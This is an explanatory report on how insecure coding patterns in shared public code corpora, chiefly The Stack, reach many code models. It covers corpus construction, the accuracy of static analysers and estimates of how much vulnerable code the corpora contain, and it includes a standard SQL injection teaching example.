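# Insecure coding patterns in shared training code and their spread across code models

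## How code models learn from public code

A code model is a language model that writes program code. Some, such as StarCoder and Qwen-Coder, specialise in code, while the GPT and Claude series are general-purpose models that also write it. Code assistants such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code build a code model into a programmer's tools. These models learn much of their programming from public code on GitHub (the largest public host of source code), the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and elsewhere. Some of that code has security flaws, some calls library functions that their maintainers have since replaced, and some carries the wrong licence. Developers of different models draw on much the same public code, so a flaw that is common there could turn up in the output of many models, and then in many unrelated programs.

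### The stages of training

Training begins with a corpus, a large collection of code or text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a file. Tokens are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token given the tokens before it, written P(next token | all earlier tokens). The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a long survey, calls next-token prediction the most fundamental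 and widely used training task. Many code models are also trained to fill a gap in the middle of a file using the code on either side, as a coding assistant must do when the cursor is halfway down a function.

The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. The penalty does not depend on the quality of the file, so the model learns what programmers usually write next, whether or not it is good practice.

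Of the 23 models whose training stages the survey tabulates, 16 continued the pretraining of an existing model and seven started from random weights. A code model can therefore pick up coding patterns from a corpus that its own developer never handled.

A pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a request for a function with more requests. Developers correct this through instruction tuning, in which they train the model further on an instruction set, a collection of requests paired with good answers. All 23 models in the survey's table went through this stage. Some instruction sets take their answers from public repositories, so public code can enter training again here. Others use answers that an older model wrote.

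Reinforcement learning is the last stage of training, and six of the 23 developers used it. The model attempts a task and receives a reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward may come from a second model trained to predict human preferences or, for code, from running the program against tests. *CodeMidas* (2026) and *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) use existing code as material for these tasks. Public code can therefore enter at every stage, but most of it enters during pretraining. The second version of The Stack, the best-known open corpus of code, holds about 900 billion tokens.

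### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and one short example

Security specialists distinguish weaknesses, which are kinds of mistake, from vulnerabilities, which are flaws in particular products. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of weaknesses run by MITRE. MITRE's introduction to the list, *New to CWE*, describes a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Once a vulnerability becomes public, it can receive its own identifier, called a CVE.

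A file in a training corpus may contain a weakness even if it isn't part of a product, isn't exposed to attackers and has no CVE. Tutorials and abandoned student projects contain a lot of such code. A model can still learn from it, and a user may then put the model's output on a public website.

SQL injection (CWE-89) shows how small the difference between safe and unsafe code can be. It ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). Programs use SQL to query databases, and both Python fragments below use it to look up an item by its name and owner.

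```python
# Joined strings: vulnerable
query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + user + "' AND itemname = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)

# Parameterised query: safe
query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND itemname = ?"
cursor.execute(query, (user, name))
```

The upper version inserts the visitor's input directly into the text of the command. In MITRE's *CWE-89* page, from which this example is adapted, an attacker with the user name wiley enters `name' OR 'a'='a` as the item name. The quotation mark after `name` closes the string early, and the rest becomes part of the command, which now ends in `OR 'a'='a'`. That condition is always true, so the database returns every item of every user. In the lower version, the question marks are placeholders. The database receives the command and the values separately, so it treats the attacker's whole input as an item name to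 search for.

For ordinary input the two versions return the same rows. A programmer who tries the code a few times will notice nothing wrong, and a reinforcement learning reward that only counts passed tests will score them equally unless one of the tests is an attack. (A customer called O'Reilly might expose the problem by accident, because the apostrophe breaks the joined command.)

Joining user input to a query with plus signs is an insecure pattern, a recurring way of writing code that leaves it open to attack. The same weakness can be written in several ways. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers on the quality of training data and generated code, illustrates it with a Python registration page that inserts the user name, email address and password directly into a formatted string instead of using plus signs.

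### What static analysers get wrong

Nobody can read a whole corpus by hand, so counts of insecure code usually come from static analysers, programs that look for flaws in code without running it. Semgrep compares source files with structural patterns and can follow data within a single file. CodeQL turns a program into a database of its syntax and the paths data takes through it. An analyst then queries that database to find, for example, text from a web form that reaches a database command unchecked.

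An analyser checking SQL code can easily raise false alarms or miss real injections. MITRE warns that an analyser may fail to recognise proper input validation and raise a false alarm. One example on its page is a PHP query that joins a browser cookie's value into the command. The repaired version still joins the value but converts it to a whole number first, so a rule that looks only for joined strings would flag it too. An analyser can also miss an injection that passes through a custom function or an outside library, especially if it has no access to the library's code. This is common in training corpora, which generally store source files without the installed libraries they call.

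Two measures describe these errors. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real flaws that the tool finds. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, counted only 43 papers that measured precision and 39 that measured recall, while 182 showed that a tool could find vulnerabilities but reported only the number found.

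The accuracy of static analyzers varies widely in the studies that have measured it. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human judgements of AI-written code. The reviewers found 39% of the samples vulnerable to the weakness that each task targeted. CodeQL had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.34, so it missed about two-thirds of the flaws. Semgrep had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.54. It passed 60% of the samples as secure, close to the reviewers' 61%, but only because its misses and false alarms roughly cancelled out. Its verdicts on individual samples agreed with theirs just 65% of the time. A plausible overall rate is therefore weak evidence that a tool has flagged the right files.

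Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, tested whether detection tools could distinguish vulnerable code from repaired code, using 20,000 cases from C and C++ projects, half of them vulnerable and half repaired. Semgrep flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable cases and 47.9% of the repaired ones. For every version of every tool tested, the chance that a vulnerable case drew more alarms than a repaired one was close to 50%. The scoring explains part of this, because it counted any sufficiently serious alarm in the files that the repair had touched, whether or not it concerned the known flaw, and a repaired file may well have other problems. Even so, users could learn almost nothing from an alarm about whether the known flaw was still there.

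Analysers do much better on narrow questions. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), CodeQL's results matched manual inspection on 37 of 40 samples. Each query targeted one specific weakness, and two errors found by manually inspecting the queries had already been corrected. False alarms also tend to recur in recognisable forms. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) examined the ten CodeQL queries for Java with the highest false alarm rates. Refining them removed 81.8% of the false alarms that the researchers had reviewed, but only 15.8% of all the findings those queries reported, partly because what counts as safe often depends on the project.

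An analyser's count of flaws in a corpus is an estimate that may be too high or too low. Comparing two sets of code with the same tool is probably more reliable than using the absolute count, as long as the sets are similar enough for the tool to produce the same errors on both.

### One library in many programs

Engineers have long worried about separate systems that fail together. The *common cause failures* entry (2015) in Electropedia, an international vocabulary of electrical engineering, covers failures of several otherwise independent items that result from a single cause. According to its note, such failures make redundancy less effective. Common-mode dependence allows these failures because several systems rely on one component, so a fault in it can affect them all together.

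Log4j is the standard software example of how a flaw in shared code spreads. It is a free Java library that records what a program is doing, and thousands of other software packages include it. In December 2021, a serious vulnerability in it became public. The vulnerability exposed more than 35,000 Java packages, over 8% of the main public Java repository, according to ISACA's *Decoding Log4j Vulnerability Lessons Learned*. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *CSRB Review*, a US government inquiry, found that many companies could not quickly work out where they were running the vulnerable code, and it expected unpatched copies to remain for perhaps a decade or longer.

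The Log4j vulnerability was serious, but the library had a name, a version number and maintainers, so anyone who found a vulnerable copy could replace it with a repaired one. An insecure pattern that a model has learned cannot be replaced this way. Each training file shifts the model's weights slightly, along with millions of other files, and the weights keep no record of each file's effect. If the author of a vulnerable file repairs it after training, the repair cannot affect the model until its developer trains again on newer code. An assistant that looks up current documentation while it works may avoid the problem for a particular request, but the weights stay the same. Many developers also do not disclose what their models trained on, and He and colleagues conclude that this prevents reliable tracing from an output to its sources.

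The copies are also harder to recognise. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* quotes a rule that products made vulnerable by the same shared code get a single CVE, while products that do not share the code should get separate ones. Suppose a thousand programmers accept a code assistant's SQL query that is built by joining strings. Each query has its own table and variable names, so each would presumably count as a separate vulnerability, and nothing in the records would connect them.

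A program that includes a faulty library always contains the fault, but a code model that learns from vulnerable code only acquires a tendency to write similar code. This tendency varies with the request, and later training may weaken it, so two models that learn from the same vulnerable file can differ in how often they write anything like it.

### The claim in four premises

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about AI systems that write, defend and test software, asserts that a model trained on public code reproduces its insecurity, that the errors track patterns in the training data, and that models trained on similar data therefore share them, at least approximately. The earlier claims make the later ones plausible but don't guarantee them. Two models might write the same flaw because they descend from the same base model or went through similar later training,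 both of which Ghanem's table lists alongside overlapping corpora. The mistake might also be easy to make. MITRE points out that human developers with vastly different coding practices can introduce the same weaknesses.

The claim comes apart into four premises, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. **The corpora contain flaws.** This calls for audits of the corpora themselves.
2. **Models reproduce those flaws.** This calls for tests of what models write, set against what they trained on.
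3. **Different models share the same flaws.** This calls for several models working on the same tasks, to see whether they have correlated flaws, meaning that they fail together more often than their separate failure rates would predict.
4. **Shared data is the cause.** This calls for experiments that change the training data and hold everything else fixed.

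## The shared corpora: how they are built and which models use them

The best-documented shared source of training code is The Stack, a corpus that BigCode released in 2022 and followed with a much larger second version in 2024. BigCode is an open research collaboration run by the software company ServiceNow and by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. BigCode publishes its data and methods, so outsiders can check which files its models were trained on and which kinds of file it discarded.

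### The Stack (2022)

To build The Stack, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) started from GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity. The log records events, such as comments on a project, but contains no code, so the team collected the names of all the repositories (project folders) that appeared in it between January 2015 and March 2022, about 221 million, and tried to download them. Over several months, they downloaded 137 million. Owners had deleted some of the others or made them private.

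Those repositories contained 51.8 billion files, but only 5.3 billion were distinct. Programmers often copy each other's files, so each distinct file appeared about ten times on average. The team identified exact copies by their git hash, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and stored each distinct file (a "blob" in git) once. They also skipped binary files and most files over 1 MB, which left 92 TB.

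The licence filter removed the most data. The team kept only code under permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which put few conditions on reuse. GH Archive had licence information for 26.4 million repositories, and the team ran a detection program on the others. About 82% of all the repositories had no detectable licence. For the 30 popular languages in the first release, the filter reduced the data from 29.6 TB to 3.1 TB.

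Kocetkov and colleagues then removed near-duplicates, files that are almost but not exactly the same. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of elements two files share divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair among hundreds of millions of files would take far too long, so the team used MinHash, which applies 256 scrambling functions to a file's elements and keeps the smallest result of each. For any one function, the chance that two files have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of matches among the 256 estimates it. An index then finds likely pairs. The team treated files as near-duplicates above a similarity of 0.85 and removed 38.6% of the permissively licensed files, leaving 195 million files and about 1.45 TB.

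They removed near-duplicates to improve model performance. They trained small models on the Python files with and without near-duplicates and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Removing near-duplicates raised the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 100 attempts from 27% to 37%. For training, they also dropped files that had very long lines, had few letters or digits, or were marked in their opening lines as automatically generated.

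The makers of The Stack offered developers a search tool called "Am I in The Stack" and a way to have their code removed. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports only nine removal requests before the first deadline. They covered 299 repositories, of which 138 were in the corpus. The next release, version 1.1, grew to 6.4 TB because it covered 358 languages instead of 30.

Kocetkov and colleagues removed a handful of repositories that set off an internal security tool during downloading, but they "did not fully scan the dataset for malware" and warned users to expect some. Version 1.2 dropped some files that had since been flagged, though BigCode describes this removal as "not exhaustive" on the dataset's page, *the stack*. Version 1.3 removes repositories whose owners opted out before 29 July 2026, along with those of users who have left GitHub.

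### The Stack v2 (2024)

For the second version, described in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) used a September 2023 copy of Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, instead of downloading GitHub again. They took only the latest state of each GitHub repository's main branch, which is the version visitors see by default.

The licence rule also changed in version 2. GH Archive had no licence information for 97% of these repositories, so the program ScanCode searched individual files for licence texts and applied each one to the files in the same part of the folder tree. Version 2 keeps permissively licensed files and files with no licence, but excludes commercially licensed code and copyleft code (whose licences require derived programs to carry the same terms). Including unlicensed files is one reason version 2 is so much bigger than version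 1.

Fifteen volunteers then looked through about 1,000 file extensions and rejected 130 as poor training material. Automatic filters removed generated files, files consisting mostly of encoded data, and files with more than 100,000 lines or very long lines. The filters kept web pages only if they had a reasonable amount of visible text. Near-deduplication was stricter than before, with a threshold of 0.7 computed on overlapping runs of five tokens. The pipeline kept one file from each group of near-duplicates, preferring repositories with more stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) and forks (copies made for further development), with the latest commit date as the tiebreaker.

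The team used StarPII, a model trained to detect personal information, to replace names, email addresses, passwords, access keys and similar data. They removed files containing answers to common benchmarks to keep test scores meaningful. This time they did scan for malware, using the antivirus program ClamAV, and deleted 59,442 files, or 0.009% of 654 million. They removed another 22,066 files after 91 users and organisations opted out.

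"The Stack v2" can refer to any of four datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| the-stack-v2 | Files with a permissive licence or none | 67.5 TB, over 3 billion files |
| the-stack-v2-dedup | The same, after near-deduplication | 32.1 TB |
| the-stack-v2-train-full | Filtered for training, 619 languages | 775 billion tokens |
| the-stack-v2-train-smol | Filtered for training, 17 programming languages plus documentation and configuration files | 525 billion tokens |

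The 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2 also trained on about 138 billion tokens of other material, including GitHub discussions, Stack Overflow answers and Wikipedia, for a total of 913 billion.

The dataset names matter when reading audits. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) reports results for a "full" and a "smol" dataset. Its full dataset has 583 million distinct files, which fits train-full rather than the corpus of three billion. Its smol dataset has 87 million, which is harder to explain because Lozhkov and colleagues' table shows about 420 million files in train-full for just 16 of smol's 17 programming languages. The copy of smol used in the audit may have been incomplete, so percentages from it deserve some caution.

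BigCode first released the training sets with only file identifiers, so users had to fetch the files from Software Heritage. According to a note on Hugging Face, those originals still contain the personal data that the StarCoder2 team removed from its own copies. Two developers who both report training on The Stack v2 may therefore have used slightly different text.

### Which steps could remove insecure code

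None of these steps checks for security weaknesses. The SQL query shown earlier, built by joining strings, passes every quality filter because it has short lines and ordinary words, and a person probably wrote it. Licence checks and opt-outs depend on a file's owner and licence terms, so they remove insecure code only by accident.

Taking the latest state of each repository helps a little. If the maintainers fixed a flaw before the archive's snapshot, the corpus gets the fixed file from that repository. But many files also have copies in other projects, and those copies may never have been fixed.

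Near-deduplication can help or harm security. Suppose a file contains 1,000 distinct runs of five tokens and a security fix replaces ten tokens in a row. At most 14 runs change. If all 14 do, the old and new versions share 986 of the 1,014 runs found in either, a similarity of 0.97, so the pipeline treats them as near-duplicates and uses stars and forks to choose which one to keep. If the unrepaired copy is in the more popular project, the repaired one is lost. But near-deduplication also reduces a vulnerable file copied by hundreds of projects to a single example, which should weaken its influence on the model. It does not reduce flaws that recur in otherwise different files.

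The malware scan uses ClamAV to compare files with signatures of known malicious programs, so it would not flag a login page that is carelessly written but not malicious.

Redaction removes secrets but leaves the code around them, so a model can still learn to write passwords into source files. For example, StarPII replaces a database password with a placeholder but keeps the line that assigns it. Redaction can also miss secrets. When Ben Allal and colleagues tested the first version of the redaction tools on 400 hand-labelled files, the detector for secret keys found only slightly more than half of the keys.

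Some developers have filtered training code by how many stars its repository had, assuming that this helped. Ben Allal and colleagues tested stars as a sign of general quality. They trained one model of 1.1 billion parameters on Python, Java and JavaScript files from The Stack, and another on only those files whose repositories had at least five stars. The filter removed about 69% of the data, and the resulting model was significantly worse at writing programs from descriptions. The tests measured only whether programs worked, so popular repositories could still contain fewer vulnerabilities, since widely used projects presumably attract more reviewers. But few developers would accept a weaker model to find out.

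### Which models and datasets use The Stack

Several models have a documented link to a version of The Stack. *OctoLong*, in the table below, is a 2026 project on training models with long stretches of code. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news article about the third version of The Stack, does not name the Nvidia and JetBrains models.

| Model | Code data | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | The Stack v1.1: Python, Java and JavaScript | Ben Allal and colleagues |
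| StarCoderBase | The Stack v1 | *Fresh Data for Coding Models* |
| ServiceNow's text-to-code product | Built on StarCoderBase models | Lozhkov and colleagues |
| StarCoder2-3B and 7B | train-smol and other material | Lozhkov and colleagues |
| StarCoder2-15B | train-full and other material | Lozhkov and colleagues |
| OpenCoder | Partly files filtered from The Stack v2 | *OctoLong* |
| OctoLong | The Stack v2, directly and through OpenCoder's data | *OctoLong* |
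| Models from Nvidia and JetBrains | Earlier versions of The Stack | *Fresh Data for Coding Models* |

The list is certainly incomplete, partly because other datasets also include code from The Stack. *Common Corpus* (2025), a collection of openly licensed and public-domain text, takes its 283 billion tokens of code from versions 1 and 2. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) uses the openly licensed part of version 2, and *MixtureVitae* (2025) draws 12.6% of its data from version 1. Someone who trains a general-purpose model on one of these datasets may therefore train on files from The Stack without using it directly.

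OctoLong draws its data from five sources, four of which lead back to GitHub. These four include 61,111 samples taken directly from The Stack v2 and another 2.8 million that OpenCoder's developers had filtered from the same corpus. The other two are GitHub discussions from the Common Pile and scientific code collected from GitHub. The fifth source is CraneCode, a synthetic dataset made for the Olmo 3 models, which contributes 1.9 million samples. A model generated these samples, but that model must itself have learned to program from existing data.

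### Newer corpora

Hugging Face built the largest new corpus, *The Stack v3* (released in 2026), by downloading 224 million repositories directly from GitHub, a crawl it finished in August 2025. The full corpus holds 113.7 TB of code. A smaller training set holds 15.9 TB, about 4.9 trillion tokens, after near-deduplication, quality filtering and redaction. The full corpus still contains near-duplicates and personal data, so users have to clean it themselves.

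Its construction otherwise follows version 2 closely. One change is that near-deduplication now runs across all programming languages at once and checks each proposed pair of files. In version 2, a bug in this step discarded more files than intended. The pipeline still chooses which near-duplicate to keep by stars, then forks, then whether the licence is permissive, then the age of the repository.

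Hugging Face's list of cleaning steps for the training set includes neither a malware scan nor a filter for vulnerable code, though the accompanying notes warn that the dataset may contain malicious code and that models can generate insecure code. The newest version therefore appears to do less about security than its predecessor, which was at least scanned with an antivirus program. The newer version also covers more than two years in which programmers were using code assistants. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* points out that a 2025 crawl includes substantial amounts of AI-written code, through which earlier models' mistakes can re-enter training.

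The open datasets of 2025 and 2026 come from different sources. Common Corpus, the Common Pile and MixtureVitae reuse The Stack, while The Stack v3 collects code from GitHub again and CraneCode consists of model-generated code. *CIDR* (2026) collects industrial code, but for software engineering research. It reports that the existing datasets it reviews use only public repositories on GitHub or similar hosts.

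Security filtering has not become standard practice. *UltraData-Code* (2026), which presents its own corpus, reports that existing pipelines identify languages, screen licences and metadata, remove generated or sensitive content, and drop near-duplicates. *Common Corpus* follows this pattern too, filtering code by file format, licence and quality, with quality rules taken from BigCode's The Stack v2. Problems that BigCode's filters miss can therefore remain in datasets that other teams believe they have cleaned themselves.

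### What closed developers disclose

There is no public record of the training data for the most widely used models. Lozhkov and colleagues reported in early 2024 that OpenAI and Google had disclosed no development details for GPT-4 and Gemini, and that the developers of Code Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-Coder had released their models' weights but not their training data. In 2026, Hugging Face wrote that most code models still train on unreleased data.

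OpenAI disclosed more about Codex, its 2021 code model. According to Kocetkov and colleagues, Codex was trained on 179 GB of Python from 54 million public GitHub repositories, though OpenAI did not release the files or state their licences. Other early developers also used GitHub. The training data for AlphaCode, BLOOM, CodeGen and InCoder included a snapshot of permissively licensed repositories that Google makes available, and PolyCoder's developers scraped GitHub themselves.

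The reason to expect overlap between closed models' training data and The Stack is their common source, GitHub. BigCode tried to download nearly every repository with recorded activity since 2015, so another large scrape of GitHub from the same years would find much of the same code. Copying makes overlap more likely because each distinct file appears about ten times on average, so two developers could download entirely different repositories and still end up with many identical files.

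Models that draw on the same source can still train on different code. The first version of The Stack kept only about a tenth of the code it had collected in its 30 languages. A developer who ignores licences could train on far more, and has a reason to do so. In Kocetkov and colleagues' experiments, small models trained on Python code under all licences solved 44% of the HumanEval problems within 100 attempts, compared with 37% for those trained on permissively licensed Python code. Developers of closed models may also add private code or give some repositories more weight than others. One of them could even have removed every file that a static analyser flagged without anyone outside the company knowing.

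## How much vulnerable code the corpora contain

Estimates of the share of vulnerable code in training corpora range from about 0.02% to about 10%, and one study found flaws of some kind in 97% of a dataset. The corpora differ, but the estimates vary mostly because researchers counted different things as flaws.

A "vulnerable sample" may be a version of a file from before a fix for a named CVE, a function that a static analyser flags, or code shown to be exploitable. An SQL query built by joining strings in an abandoned student project almost certainly has no CVE, but a static analyser would probably flag it. Nobody could tell from the file alone whether an attacker could exploit it.

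### Files that programmers later fixed

Jahanshahi and Mockus searched The Stack v2 for known vulnerabilities without analysing the code itself. They used World of Code, a research archive that holds the version histories of nearly all public open-source projects and more than 26 billion blobs (the contents of individual file versions). In git, programmers save their changes in commits, each with a short message describing the change. World of Code compares a project's files before and after each commit and records which blob replaced which. By looking up a blob's git hash, the researchers could check whether anyone had replaced that exact file with a newer version in any public repository. An unchanged copy in one project therefore counts as outdated if the original project has updated the file.

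In the full set, 17.3% of blobs had a newer version. The researchers searched the commit messages for words such as "fix", "bug", "error" and "patch", and found that a fix had changed 17.3% of these outdated blobs (the matching percentages are a coincidence). In the small set, 10.2% of blobs had a newer version, and a fix had changed 14.4% of those. Fixes had therefore changed about 3% of all blobs in the full set and 1.5% in the small one. These are bug fixes of every kind, and most presumably have nothing to do with security.

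Jahanshahi and Mockus looked for security fixes by searching commit messages for CVE identifiers. Across the whole small set, they found 19,944 blobs that a programmer had replaced in a commit whose message included one. There were 6,947 distinct CVEs in these messages. The small set has 87,175,702 blobs, so the share is about 0.02%, or roughly one blob in 4,400.

The full set has no complete CVE count. In a sample, 2.36% of the fixed blobs had a commit that named a CVE, which would make about 0.07% of the full set. This estimate is rough because the researchers sampled one in 128 commits, not blobs, so a file changed in many projects was more likely to be included. The sampled commits had changed 5.07 million blobs. Multiplying that by 128, as the paper suggests, gives 649 million, more than the 583 million blobs in the dataset. The shares of fixed blobs in both sets come from the same kind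 of sample, so they are rough too. The CVE count for the small set is complete, so it avoids this problem.

Jahanshahi and Mockus credit deduplication for the lower proportion of buggy files in the small set. Deduplication may well have helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The small set should be a subset of the full one, but the two lists of blobs overlapped by only 26%.

### Errors in the commit search

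The method assumes that every file changed in a commit that names a CVE was vulnerable, but programmers often change many files in one commit. In the sample from the full set, 845 such commits changed 20,765 blobs, about 25 each. Some of these commits probably updated a whole library in which only one or two files had the flaw. Others may have edited documentation along with the code, and the small set includes documentation.

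Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023) were stricter in *Large Scale Study of Orphan Vulnerabilities in the Software Supply Chain*. They discarded README files and similar text, as well as every vulnerability whose fix changed more than one file. Their software also looked for projects that had reverted a fixed file to its vulnerable version, perhaps because the fix had broken something. Jahanshahi and Mockus's search would count the fixed version as vulnerable if a programmer named the CVE when undoing the fix.

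Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 randomly chosen fix commits by hand and found three that were not clearly bug fixes. With a sample this small, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 38%. The check covered bug fixes in general, and they report no similar check of the commits that named a CVE. They suggest a manual review as future work.

The search also misses a lot. Many programmers fix a vulnerability without naming a CVE, and many vulnerabilities never receive one. Older versions of a vulnerable file are another gap. One flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, survived through 56 successive versions of a file before the maintainers fixed it in March 2021. Their fix replaced only the last of the 56. Each earlier version had given way to the next in some ordinary commit, so the search would normally pass over it, although it contained the same flaw. (It would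 count an earlier version if another project had jumped from that version straight to the repaired one and mentioned the CVE.)

The 0.02% is therefore probably too low, even as an estimate of the share of files with publicly known vulnerabilities. But nobody has measured how many files the search wrongly includes or how many it misses.

### Orphan vulnerabilities

BigCode took the latest state of each repository, but the corpus still contains many outdated files. These are probably copies in other projects, whose owners never updated them. Fixes made after the September 2023 snapshot may explain some of the outdated files, but they can't be the main reason, because the median date of the commits that updated the files was June 2020, more than three years earlier.

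Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2022), in *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software*, call a flaw an orphan vulnerability if it remains in copied code after another project has discovered and fixed it. They traced four vulnerabilities through World of Code. The clearest case was a flaw in libpng, a library for reading PNG images. More than three years after the fix, 63,441 projects still had a potentially vulnerable version of the file, while only 458 had replaced theirs with a presumably fixed one. The researchers examined 88 active projects by hand and found that 82 still contained the vulnerable code and six had since fixed or deleted the file. They offered the 82 projects a patch; seven accepted it and one updated the library instead.

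Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that exposed protected data, had a better outcome. Seven years after its discovery, 3,156 projects had a fixed version of the affected file and 121 still had a vulnerable one. Nearly all of the 121 were inactive copies of the OpenSSL project. Publicity and time evidently help, but few vulnerabilities get as much publicity as Heartbleed did.

The 2023 study by Reid and colleagues covered far more cases. It started from 3,615 vulnerable files, each linked to a CVE and a fix, and looked for exact copies of any version that predated the fix. Programmers had copied 3,014 of these files into other projects, for a total of just over three million copies in about 719,000 projects. Of those copies, 94.4% never changed, only 3.3% were later updated to the fixed version, and the other 2.3% changed in ways that the researchers could not classify.

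These numbers have errors in both directions. The search missed copies with even a small edit. It also missed the great majority of known vulnerabilities, because the researchers could not match them to a fix in a single file. But some early versions counted as vulnerable may predate the flaw, and a project can contain a vulnerable file without using it in a vulnerable way.

A vulnerable file in the 2023 study had about 1,000 copies on average. Deduplication greatly reduces that number in a corpus, but the copies often come from different versions of the file, and exact deduplication keeps one copy of each version because their hashes differ. There were 56 vulnerable versions of the OpenSSL file, 90 of the file behind Heartbleed and up to 951 of the libpng file.

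Near-deduplication should merge many of these versions, but it does not always keep the repaired one, and versions written years apart may be too different to merge. The 19,944 blobs in the small set remained after both kinds of deduplication.

### Files that nobody ever changed

The CVE search can find a vulnerable file only if somebody later replaced it. In the full set, 62% of blobs were the first version of a file, and 94.5% of those had no successor. In the small set, the figures were 55% and 95.4%. More than half of each dataset therefore consists of files with only one version recorded in World of Code, and the search could not have counted any of them, however insecure they were. Among the roughly 8.9 million blobs in the small set with a newer version, about 0.2% are linked to a CVE, ten times the overall share.

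Jahanshahi and Mockus take a file's lack of changes as a sign of low quality. They reason that the first version of heavily used code is rarely free of errors, so a file that nobody ever corrected probably had few users. They acknowledge that they infer this without direct evidence.

Many of these files plausibly saw little use. The 2023 study of orphan vulnerabilities found that the median project had seven commits and was active for a single month, and that 71% had a single author, though these figures cover only projects that had copied a vulnerable file. But a short function that does one job correctly may never need a change, and a file written shortly before the snapshot has had no time to be changed. A mature file can also look like a first version if a programmer edits it slightly before adding it to a new project, because the edit gives it a new hash.

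Fewer people have looked for security flaws in a little-used file than in a popular one, but the little-used file does not necessarily have more of them. A reasonable first test would be to run the same static analyser on changed and unchanged files of similar length and purpose, which Jahanshahi and Mockus did not do. Without such a test, the finding is better evidence that most training code has had little review than that the code is bad.

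### Functions that static analysers flag

Static analysers can examine files that nobody ever fixed, and they produce much higher counts. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran the largest scan, reported in *Quality In, Quality Out*, to prepare data for a retraining experiment. They ran Semgrep with 686 rules, 582 of them about security, on 4,413,130 Python functions from the first version of The Stack. Semgrep flagged 219,723 functions, or 4.98%. About a fifth of these, or about 1% of all the functions, had a security issue.

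The most common security issue was unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502), in which a program rebuilds objects from stored data without checking where the data came from. An attacker who supplies the data may make the program perform unauthorised actions. Other common security issues were the use of broken cryptographic algorithms, SQL injection, and the execution of user input as code or system commands. More than half of all the issues were breaches of good practice, most often opening a text file without specifying its character encoding.

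Improta and colleagues checked 400 randomly chosen alerts by hand and judged 97.75% of them correct. Semgrep's precision was only 52% in the study of AI-written code described earlier, but the tasks were different. A reader can quickly confirm that an encoding is missing, while deciding whether a function is open to attack takes judgement. If about 80 of the 400 alerts concerned security and all nine mistakes were among them, the precision for security alerts would still be about 89%. The check did not cover flaws that Semgrep missed.

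Scans probably miss many flaws. *SPLASH* (2026), a paper on finding security flaws in generated code, points out that analysers are good at flagging dangerous code, but that a missing check often leaves nothing for a rule to match. For example, a function that deletes a record without checking the user's permission looks like ordinary code. The choice of tool also limits which weaknesses a scan can find. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), CodeQL covered only some of the weaknesses that the researchers wanted to study.

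The 4.4 million functions are not typical of the corpus either. Improta and colleagues kept only functions with an English description of at least ten words, and left out tests and long functions. Documented code may be more careful than average, and a short function has fewer places for a mistake. Both effects would make the 1% figure too low for the corpus as a whole.

Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, found a higher rate using Bandit, a security analyser for Python. They ran it on part of CodeSearchNet, a collection of documented functions from GitHub. Bandit flagged 6,965 of 113,811 functions (6%), and they did not check the alerts by hand. Some of the gap between 1% and 6% comes from different definitions of a security problem. For example, Xia and Alalfi count a web request without a time limit as a vulnerability, while Improta and colleagues list it as a good-practice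 issue.

### Why one study found flaws in 97% of a dataset

*An Empirical Study of Code Smells in Transformer-based Code Generation Techniques* (Siddiq, Majumder and colleagues, 2022) reports the highest figures, for Python code from three datasets: CodeXGLUE, whose functions were filtered from CodeSearchNet; APPS, which contains solutions to programming problems; and Code Clippy, which comes from GitHub repositories. The study's main tool was Pylint, which checks style and general quality as well as likely errors. It flagged 97% of the samples from CodeXGLUE, 69% from APPS and 39% from Code Clippy.

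Few of these alerts concern security. The most frequent included undefined variables, bad indentation and overlong lines. Undefined variables arise partly because cutting a function out of its file removes the lines that define the names it uses. Improta and colleagues attribute the gap between their 5% and these results to the choice of tool. They had also automatically reformatted all their functions before the scan, which removed the indentation and line-length problems.

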